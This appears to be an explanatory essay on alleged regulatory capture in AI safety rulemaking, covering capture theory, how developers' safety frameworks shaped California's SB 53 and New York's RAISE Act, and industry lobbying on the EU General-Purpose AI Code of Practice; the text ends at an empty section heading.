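# Regulatory Capture and Incumbent Advantage in Industry-Written AI Safety Rules

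## What regulatory capture means and why it is alleged in AI safety

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics allege it in AI safety because the companies that build the most capable models also write the safety policies that lawmakers draw on. The allegation became a public dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint standards body. OpenAI confirmed this on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere,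 called the idea a cartel in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, and Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made much the same complaint in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

Cohere sells AI systems to banks and defence ministries, and would have to compete under whatever standards its larger rivals set. Gomez may still be right, but both sides have a financial stake in the answer, so it helps to define "capture" before asking who is guilty of it.

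### Where the idea comes from

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was attacking the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

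Stigler asked why an industry with political power would seek regulation instead of money. His answer was that an industry has to share a subsidy with every new firm that enters, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. American oil import quotas, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices at the time. By Stigler's figures, the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with new ones. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

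Voters tolerate this because each of them loses very little. Nobody holds a referendum on oil quotas, and few people would study the issue if there were one, while refiners have strong reason to follow it closely.

Stigler's main test concerned trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited truck size and weight, and the railways wanted low limits because they were losing short-haul freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for a truck serving two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for one serving a single station, which did not compete with the trains. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railways, and where the roads were better. A legislature worried about road damage would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, so even the theory's founding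 evidence may partly reflect the public interest. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, marked the article's fiftieth anniversary with an essay that praised the article but listed overclaiming first among its weaknesses.

Later scholars tried to define capture more precisely. In a 2006 review, quoted in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó gave two senses of the term. Broadly, capture is the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Narrowly, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The narrow sense fits AI poorly because the leading developers are not monopolies, and much of the argument concerns what new laws and codes should contain rather than the conduct of an existing agency. The broad sense covers too much, since it would include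 lobbying that persuaded a legislature not to make a mistake.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets two conditions for capture. Regulation must move away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended and worked for that move, so merely benefiting from a rule does not count as capture.

### Two kinds of capture, and opposite kinds of lobbying

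Stigler had in mind what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which an industry adds or shapes rules to make it harder for rivals to enter or compete. The standard example is American aviation. The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, decided which airlines could fly, and by 1971, when Stigler wrote, it had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up. Carpenter and Moss think this case comes closest to meeting their standard of proof, but they say that even here evidence of the airlines' intent and action remains elusive.

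In corrosive capture, by contrast, the industry weakens, delays or removes rules it dislikes. In the 1990s and early 2000s two federal banking regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. Legislatures had not repealed the state laws, but the laws no longer bound a large part of the market. Carpenter and Moss say that most talk of capture in recent decades has concerned this kind, and that it has little in common with what Stigler's generation feared.

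Companies ask for opposite things under the two kinds of capture. A company that wants an entry barrier asks for licences or mandatory tests. A company that wants to weaken regulation, or corrosive capture, asks for exemptions, delay, or a weak national law that cancels strict local ones. If critics count both a developer's support for one safety bill and its opposition to the next as proof of capture, no evidence could contradict their theory. For the accusation to be useful, they have to specify which kind of capture they mean and why the company would gain from it.

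Carpenter and Moss expect firms to unite more easily behind deregulation, which saves them all money, than behind entry barriers, which leave some of them worse off. A dispute that divides AI developers, like the one in September 2026, therefore looks more like a fight over entry barriers. The division isn't proof, since small developers would also object to a fair rule that cost them money.

A single law can contain both kinds. On Dickinson's account, California legislators rushed to pass the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 to head off a ballot initiative, and relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened its requirements. Yet early drafts also defined personal information so broadly that they threatened many smaller advertising-technology firms, while the dominant platforms could still argue that their own practices weren't covered. Dickinson opposes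 most technology-specific legislation and chose an example that supports that position, but the pattern is plausible, with the largest firms getting a rule that is weaker than the public wanted but still too burdensome for their small rivals.

The charge of corrosive capture is also made about AI. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) describes companies using technical safeguards to weaken legal duties. In a consultation on the draft EU AI Act, Google argued that developers should prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, which allow computation on data while limiting who can see it. It added that doing so would make it hard to show compliance with the draft's dataset requirements or to give the authorities direct access to the datasets. The technologies do protect privacy, but they would also have given Google a reason to show regulators less.

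Capture can happen without a bribe or a threat. In cognitive capture (Carpenter and Moss say "cultural"), regulators come to see problems as the industry does. In information capture, a firm gains control over decisions through the volume and complexity of the information it supplies. The idea of capture dates back to at least 1892, when the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older such a body grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only that one interested lawyer predicted they would.

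### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

AI safety rules can benefit AI companies even though many people who argue for the rules have no stake in any AI company. Their support is therefore not a sufficient answer to the charge of capture, though defenders of the rules often cite it as one. The economist Bruce Yandle explained why in 1983 with his phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on the Lord's day was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close. Since the Baptists supplied the moral argument, the bootleggers could profit from the bans without arguing for them.

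R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies Yandle's model to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists, who sincerely believe in the rules they support. R Street is hardly neutral, since it makes this comparison under the heading "AI Technopanics". Sincere advocates and self-interested firms can want the same rule, so firms may profit from a rule even if its advocates are sincere, and the advocates may still be right about the need for it. Yandle's model explains how a rule gains support, but it can't be used to judge whether the rule is good. The roles are harder to separate in AI than in Yandle's original example, because one company can employ both researchers who fear the technology and lobbyists who see a commercial advantage in regulating it.

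A firm may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its competitors more. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs". A testing programme that takes fifty specialists is a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users but may put a start-up out of business. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) cites Hewlett-Packard's support for stricter environmental controls as an example of the strategy.

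It is easy to suspect large firms of supporting a rule because it keeps out competitors, but hard to prove it. When American regulators limited cotton dust in textile mills, the large firms complied and then stopped asking for changes. The economist Kip Viscusi presumed that they had come to value the rule because its capital costs kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms could equally have stayed silent out of inertia, because American regulations are hard to change, or because the public broadly supported clean air in mills.

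### The terms of the AI argument

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, though each law sets its own threshold. An incumbent is a developer that already leads the market when a rule is made. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks list the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. They also describe the capability levels that would call for stronger precautions, and the precautions themselves, which may include tighter security around the model, restrictions on its use, or a decision not to release it. The company writes the framework and can revise it. A law that requires every developer to have a framework will usually cost the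 least for companies that already have one.

Developers also differ in how they release models. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it, and the developer can't monitor its use or take it back. Under closed deployment, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers send in requests, so the developer can monitor use and cut people off. People were already arguing heatedly about which approach is safer in November 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the summit, addressed the argument that regulation would benefit only the biggest companies. It replied that not every safety rule is capture and that even challengers were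 asking governments to step in.

Finally, several laws use a compute threshold to decide whom they cover. It counts the arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that went into training a model. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or fragment of a word in the training text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 10 trillion tokens. This number appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. Two models with the same count can differ a good deal in ability, since better data and methods get more out of each operation.

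### Why AI looks prone to capture

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. In his account, powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, a moral element that Stigler's account lacked. Dickinson, drawing on Metcalf's article, identifies three features that make AI and other high-technology industries susceptible to capture: rapid innovation, information asymmetry (the firm knows more about its product and risks than the regulator does) and the concentration of resources in a few companies.

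These features reinforce one another. Because AI changes quickly, regulators' knowledge becomes outdated, and they must keep asking the companies for information. They often lack the expertise to check the answers. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office reported "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise". Even a well-staffed agency would lack what Dickinson calls contextual understanding, such as how a company adjusts a model in use and the trade-offs it makes in doing so. The firms that hold this knowledge can also pay lobbyists to suggest the wording of a rule and lawyers to contest its meaning afterwards. Dickinson expects them to offer their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that competitors with different designs or less money will struggle to follow them.

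Metcalf's argument gives good reason to look for capture in AI safety rules, but it identifies risk factors and doesn't show that capture has occurred. Other industries have had the same risk factors without capturing their regulators entirely. Drug companies, for example, have plenty of money and know far more about their products than any official does. Yet Carpenter and Moss's book, which examines American agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation, reports that in every case capture was far from complete.

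### Three claims inside one accusation

Someone who says that AI companies have captured safety regulation is making three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that developers' influence changed what the rules contain. Drafts, meeting records and borrowed wording can show this, and it is usually the easiest part of the allegation to establish. It is also the least damning by itself, since governments hold consultations so that knowledgeable people will influence the result.

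Another claim is that the rules favour the leading developers over their competitors, or leave them better off than they would otherwise have been. Finding winners is not enough to show this. The economist Roger Noll warned that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will always succeed. Influence also doesn't guarantee that the biggest firms benefit most. Under the oil quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refineries received rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms had more political influence than their share of the market would suggest.

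The last is that the public is worse off as a result, which depends on what the rule is compared with. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" when the public would do better with no rule or a complete replacement, and "weak" when industry influence has reduced the good a rule does but left it worth having. A safety law that gives Anthropic or OpenAI an advantage but also prevents a disaster would be weakly captured at most, and the sensible response would be to repair it. If the law raised costs without reducing any risk, the case for repeal would be strong. If the companies have weakened a law until it does little, the remedy is a tougher law, although people who allege capture usually demand the opposite.

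That habit also makes the accusation useful to industry. A post on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, describes companies that allege capture to defeat regulation they would dislike anyway, and Carpenter and Moss complain that casual claims of capture often come with a demand to abandon the policy. Gomez, by contrast, writes that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them. But he called the standards body a cartel while it was still under discussion, so he could point to the influence his larger rivals were seeking but could only predict the advantage and the harm.

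## How company safety policies become legal duties

In September 2025 California became the first American state to require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York has since passed a nearly identical requirement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Anthropic had published such a framework two years before California acted, and most of its larger competitors had followed. The idea and much of the frameworks' structure therefore came from industry, although some of the companies' voluntary promises did not become law.

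### From one company's policy to a shared one

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with advice from the non-profit now called METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling pathogens, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model's abilities exceeded what the precautions for its level were designed to handle. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and both used the same basic sequence of thresholds, tests and precautions.

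Governments took up the sequence at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea issued the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and sixteen companies signed them. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The companies would set those thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which kept Anthropic's promise to pause in some form.

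Cohere, Aidan Gomez's company, was among the signatories, so it had accepted the idea of published frameworks two years before he called the proposed standards body a cartel. The two positions are consistent, because pledging to write your own policy is very different from agreeing to meet standards that your competitors write.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, supplied shared definitions. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's papers divided a framework into standard parts, such as identifying risks, testing for them, mitigating them and assigning responsibility inside the company. A June 2025 Forum report used the phrase "frontier AI frameworks" in its title, and California adopted the term "frontier AI framework" a few months later. The phrase was already fairly common, so the match is weak evidence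 that California borrowed it from the Forum. The Forum's larger contribution was probably to make several companies' separate habits look like one practice, which a legislature could then describe as the industry's own.

### Two legislatures

California first tried a stricter approach with SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill's two main parts. Developers would have had to submit safety plans, and they would have had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or very large financial damage. The attorney general could have sought damages if a breach caused such harm. A court could have found a developer's plan inadequate even if the developer had followed it fully.

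Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it applied stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He also convened a group of AI experts. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* states that the group's recommendations shaped the transparency duties he added to a new bill, SB 53, in July 2025. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists the bill's official sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. All three are advocacy groups that develop no models, which makes them "Baptists" in Yandle's terms.

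They and the legislature nonetheless built on what the companies were already doing. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, includes a legislative finding that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks "an industry best practice". The legislature's main objection was that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, and it concluded that reporting must be mandatory.

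SB 53 omits the general duty of reasonable care that was in SB 1047, and it has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks the developer cannot control. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after industry lobbying. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a version of its own policy that no longer included its unconditional promise to pause.

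New York went through a similar change in a few months. The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment replaced the original article with a new one, much of it taken from California law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

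The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's finding about industry best practice almost word for word and lists the same ten topics for a framework in the same order. Newsom had invited other states to copy California's law, calling it a blueprint for them in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A practice that began in one company thus became law in two states, and New York's legislators could adopt it without consulting any developer.

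### The same duty in a policy and in a statute

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to publish the policy and to post any change before it took effect. Its board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Employees could report breaches internally, but nobody outside the company could enforce these commitments.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, a class defined by training compute and revenue, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. That deadline is looser than Anthropic's promise to publish first. The statute adds enforcement. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework, and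 the company may not retaliate against safety staff who report a violation to the state.

For most of the framework's ten topics, the law requires the developer to describe its approach but lets the developer choose the approach.

| Subject | What SB 53 fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Which model capabilities could lead to it |
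| Thresholds | The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses them | Where they lie |
| Tests | The developer must publish summaries of its assessments and their results | Which tests to run and what counts as passing |
| Mitigations | The framework must describe how the developer applies them and reviews their adequacy | What is adequate |
| Outside assessors | The developer must disclose how far they were involved | Whom to hire and what they may see |
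| Risks from internal use | Summaries go to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The alternative schedule and the method of assessment |

Suppose one developer sets its biological threshold at a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen, and another sets it at a model that helps an expert design a new one. A model that can only help the novice would trigger precautions at the first company but not the second, and both would comply with SB 53. Neither law bars a company from releasing a model that crosses the company's threshold, unless its own framework forbids the release.

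The developer also chooses which document becomes binding. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not violate the framework. However, the act separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

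New York requires slightly more than California, though none of its additions sets a threshold or a test. Its frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each topic, while California's need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A New York developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-risk summaries. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay its costs.

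### Where the two laws stand in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The codified framework section in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* lists no amendments to the original 2025 act. California's main addition in the 2026 session was separate legislation on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as a state-recognised system of independent verification. By January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that SB 53 covers. The department invited comments from academics, government bodies, industry and the open-source community in its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

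Hochul signed the RAISE amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the enacted law is the Californian version. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, checked in November 2026, still lists January 1, 2027 as the effective date.

So far, no federal statute overrides either law. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal those laws itself. Only Congress could do that, and two drafts from 2026 propose it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June. Stan (2026), in *Senate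 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws. It would restore, at national level, the kind of standard both states gave up, by giving developers a duty of care and letting Washington block unsafe models.

Enforcement is only beginning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group says it did not do so for its newest models. If the group is right, SB 53 is working as designed, because OpenAI would have broken the law by failing to keep its own commitment.

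Attorney General Rob Bonta has pursued OpenAI on what looks like broader ground. He served a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in November. The suit alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed and tested models without the safeguards necessary to protect the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). To decide which safeguards were necessary, a court would need a standard of comparison, and the most obvious one is what other developers do.

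### How industry practice becomes the meaning of the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for this process, in which the organisations that a law regulates come to determine what it means. She developed the idea from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but gave little detail on what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with visible measures such as written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to other employers until most large ones had them. Judges then began to accept the existence of these measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman and her colleagues examined federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference had grown over time.

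Privacy law offers a closer parallel. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarises research by the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology companies met privacy rules with extensive documentation and procedures that gave consumers weak protection. Its own interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies found a similar gap between formal processes and changes to products. More encouragingly, although ethics staff had little authority over products, they could get changes made when they presented them as necessary for regulatory compliance. A safety team at a frontier developer may likewise find its framework easier to defend once breaking it is illegal.

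SB 53 leaves plenty of room for this process. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", a phrase the act never defines. A court may also have to decide whether a statement was "reasonable under the circumstances" or a change was "material". Courts could easily settle such questions by looking to common practice. The AI case goes further than Edelman's in one respect, because California's legislature deferred to developers' thresholds in the statute itself, while judges took decades to defer to employers' procedures.

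But courts don't have to accept industry custom as the standard of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did without them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting available precautions. SB 53 preserves this possibility by stating that its duties add to those under other laws, so a developer could follow its own safety framework fully and still lose a negligence case.

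### Does moving first pay?

Dickinson argues that early technology-specific laws can lock in early designs and entrench incumbents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could comply with a framework law mostly by relabelling what they already had, while a later competitor has to build the staff, tests and documents first. A competitor that manages risk differently, say by releasing a model to small groups and watching for problems instead of testing against capability thresholds, must either adopt thresholds or explain to the state why its framework has none. When it describes how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", it will be referring to a consensus formed largely by its rivals.

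A duty to follow your own policy is usually easy to meet, and the two statutes generally leave rivals free to write different policies. Neither requires Anthropic's safety levels or OpenAI's risk categories. Developers below the revenue threshold need not write a framework, so the companies that could suffer from a late start are also large. Several of them, including Meta and xAI, had already promised frameworks at Seoul. There is also a reason to regulate procedures that is unrelated to favouring incumbents. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the risks are still too uncertain, and the technology too changeable, for rules that focus narrowly on the properties of particular models. They want the law to focus on how large developers conduct themselves, partly so that the public and the government can learn what the risks are.

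The duty may even work against early movers. The attorney general can check whether a company has kept to precise published thresholds and run the specific tests it promised, but has little to check if the company promised only to "consider appropriate measures." The easiest way to comply with a law like SB 53 is therefore to promise less. A latecomer can write its framework with that in mind, whereas a company with years of detailed public commitments has to keep them or explain publicly why it is dropping them. If the law has a bias, it seems to favor vague promises, which companies of any size can make.

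The first-mover argument becomes stronger if the state starts to specify what frameworks must contain. *An Act to amend the general business law*, a New York State Senate bill from Senator Andrew Gounardes, would make the new office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Another Senate proposal would require each large developer to hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its framework and where the framework needed more clarity and detail. Officials and auditors would then have to decide what a good framework contains, and they would look first at the existing ones. A minimum modelled on Anthropic's or OpenAI's practice would leave a rival much less free to write its own framework. It could also remove the main weakness of both laws, which is that a developer can comply with a poor framework as easily as with a good one.

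## Developers' influence on the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

California and New York let developers decide most of what a safety framework contains. The European Union specifies much more in its Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025. AI companies took part throughout the ten months of drafting, and most of what they asked for would have weakened the Code. They got much of what they wanted on discrimination and copyright, but less on safety.

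### Who drafted the Code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law, for instance. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" to the public. The Act states these duties briefly, and the Code explains how to fulfil them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

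The Act gives AI companies a special role in drawing up a code. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, may invite all model providers to "participate", while civil society groups, academics and the rest of industry "may support the process". Campaigners took part because the Commission chose to open the process to them.

The Commission appointed thirteen outside experts, mostly academics and policy researchers, to write the Code, rather than the companies. The experts started work in September 2024 and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, some 1,000 participants could comment through plenaries and workshops. The final text came out more than two months after the Act's deadline of May 2, 2025.

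### Access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that oppose corporate influence in politics, investigated the code's drafting and published their findings in April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU member states. It claims that the companies had far better access to the drafters than anyone else.

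Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. About 350 other organisations, among them rights groups, universities and small European firms, had to rely on crowded online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said participants could respond to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. Van der Geest said officials told them at that stage that only minor changes were still possible.

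The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. But the Commission's announcement of the first draft, reproduced in theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, lists "a dedicated workshop" for providers among the draft's sources. Regnier would have had a better defence if he had cited Article 56, which gives providers a larger role than other groups.

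Google, by contrast, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers, but access is a better measure of influence here than headcount, because hundreds of people sharing ten questions have less chance of changing a text than a few dozen companies meeting its drafters.

Access may have become more unequal near the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission was holding bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and had shown the latest text only to them. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which campaigns for strict enforcement of the Act. If they are right, this matters more than the earlier workshops, because the public saw no new draft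 between March and July and nobody outside this small group could have objected to late changes.

The campaign groups also questioned the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process. The French consultancy Wavestone led a consortium with Intellera, an Italian consultancy, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which described itself as "a key partner" to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included all the largest technology companies.

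Insiders told the groups that the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can make some more prominent than others, but the investigation gives no example of the contractors doing so. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management quoted in the investigation, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem.

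### How discrimination became optional

The Code's list of systemic risks determines what providers of the most advanced models must test for. The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a digital-rights group, wanted broader wording because providers might neglect discrimination against small minorities if only "large-scale" cases counted. The second draft split the list into "systemic risks," which providers had to assess, and "additional" risks, which they only had to consider. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* notes that large-scale illegal discrimination stayed on the mandatory list.

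Google and Microsoft then each asked for it to become optional. Corporate Europe Observatory found that their papers made this request in identical words and concluded that the two competitors had coordinated. That is the most likely explanation, although a trade association could have written the sentence for both.

The third draft changed the code so that a provider would have to assess discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model. Assessing privacy risks was also optional, according to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Civil society groups warned in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that outside assessors would examine only the risks that a provider had selected. Providers could also argue that they did not have to tell companies building products on their models about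 the other risks.

Google and Microsoft had a legal argument, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites earlier language models that associated Muslims with violence and résumé-screening systems that disadvantaged candidates by race and sex. It traces the gap to the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the drafters may have reached the same reading without lobbying. But CDT points out that the Act's preamble expressly names harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks.

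The final text kept discrimination off the mandatory list of systemic risks, which has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, but they decide for themselves whether the risks they find are systemic. Other parts of the Act deal with discrimination in particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

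### Copyright checks on other people's datasets

One participant told the campaign groups that industry resisted the copyright provisions far more than it resisted outside evaluation. The employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter in one document.

The second draft would have committed signatories to copyright due diligence on third-party training datasets. An unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, asked the drafters to delete two copyright measures, arguing that they would force providers to prove compliance and would reverse the burden of proof. The investigation quotes nearly the same words from Google's and Microsoft's papers. Another unsigned paper in the register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, made the milder request that due diligence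 be subject to "reasonable efforts".

The third draft used that phrase, saying that signatories would "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about third-party datasets. "Reasonable efforts" is a stock legal phrase, so the match doesn't prove that the drafters took it from a lobbyist, but industry had requested the change.

The final copyright chapter went further in the companies' favour, because it has no specific measure on third-party datasets. Its detailed rules on collecting data apply to web crawling. For example, signatories must not bypass paywalls and must keep their crawlers away from sites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. A company that downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books may still break copyright law, but the crawling rules would not apply to the download. This is a practical concern, since Meta used LibGen,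 a library of 7.5 million pirated books, to train Llama 3.

Rights holders did better on model outputs. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final text requires appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against it, and signatories must forbid infringing uses in their terms. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, said that members had secured important protections for copyright and fundamental rights, and that providers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

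### The safety and security chapter

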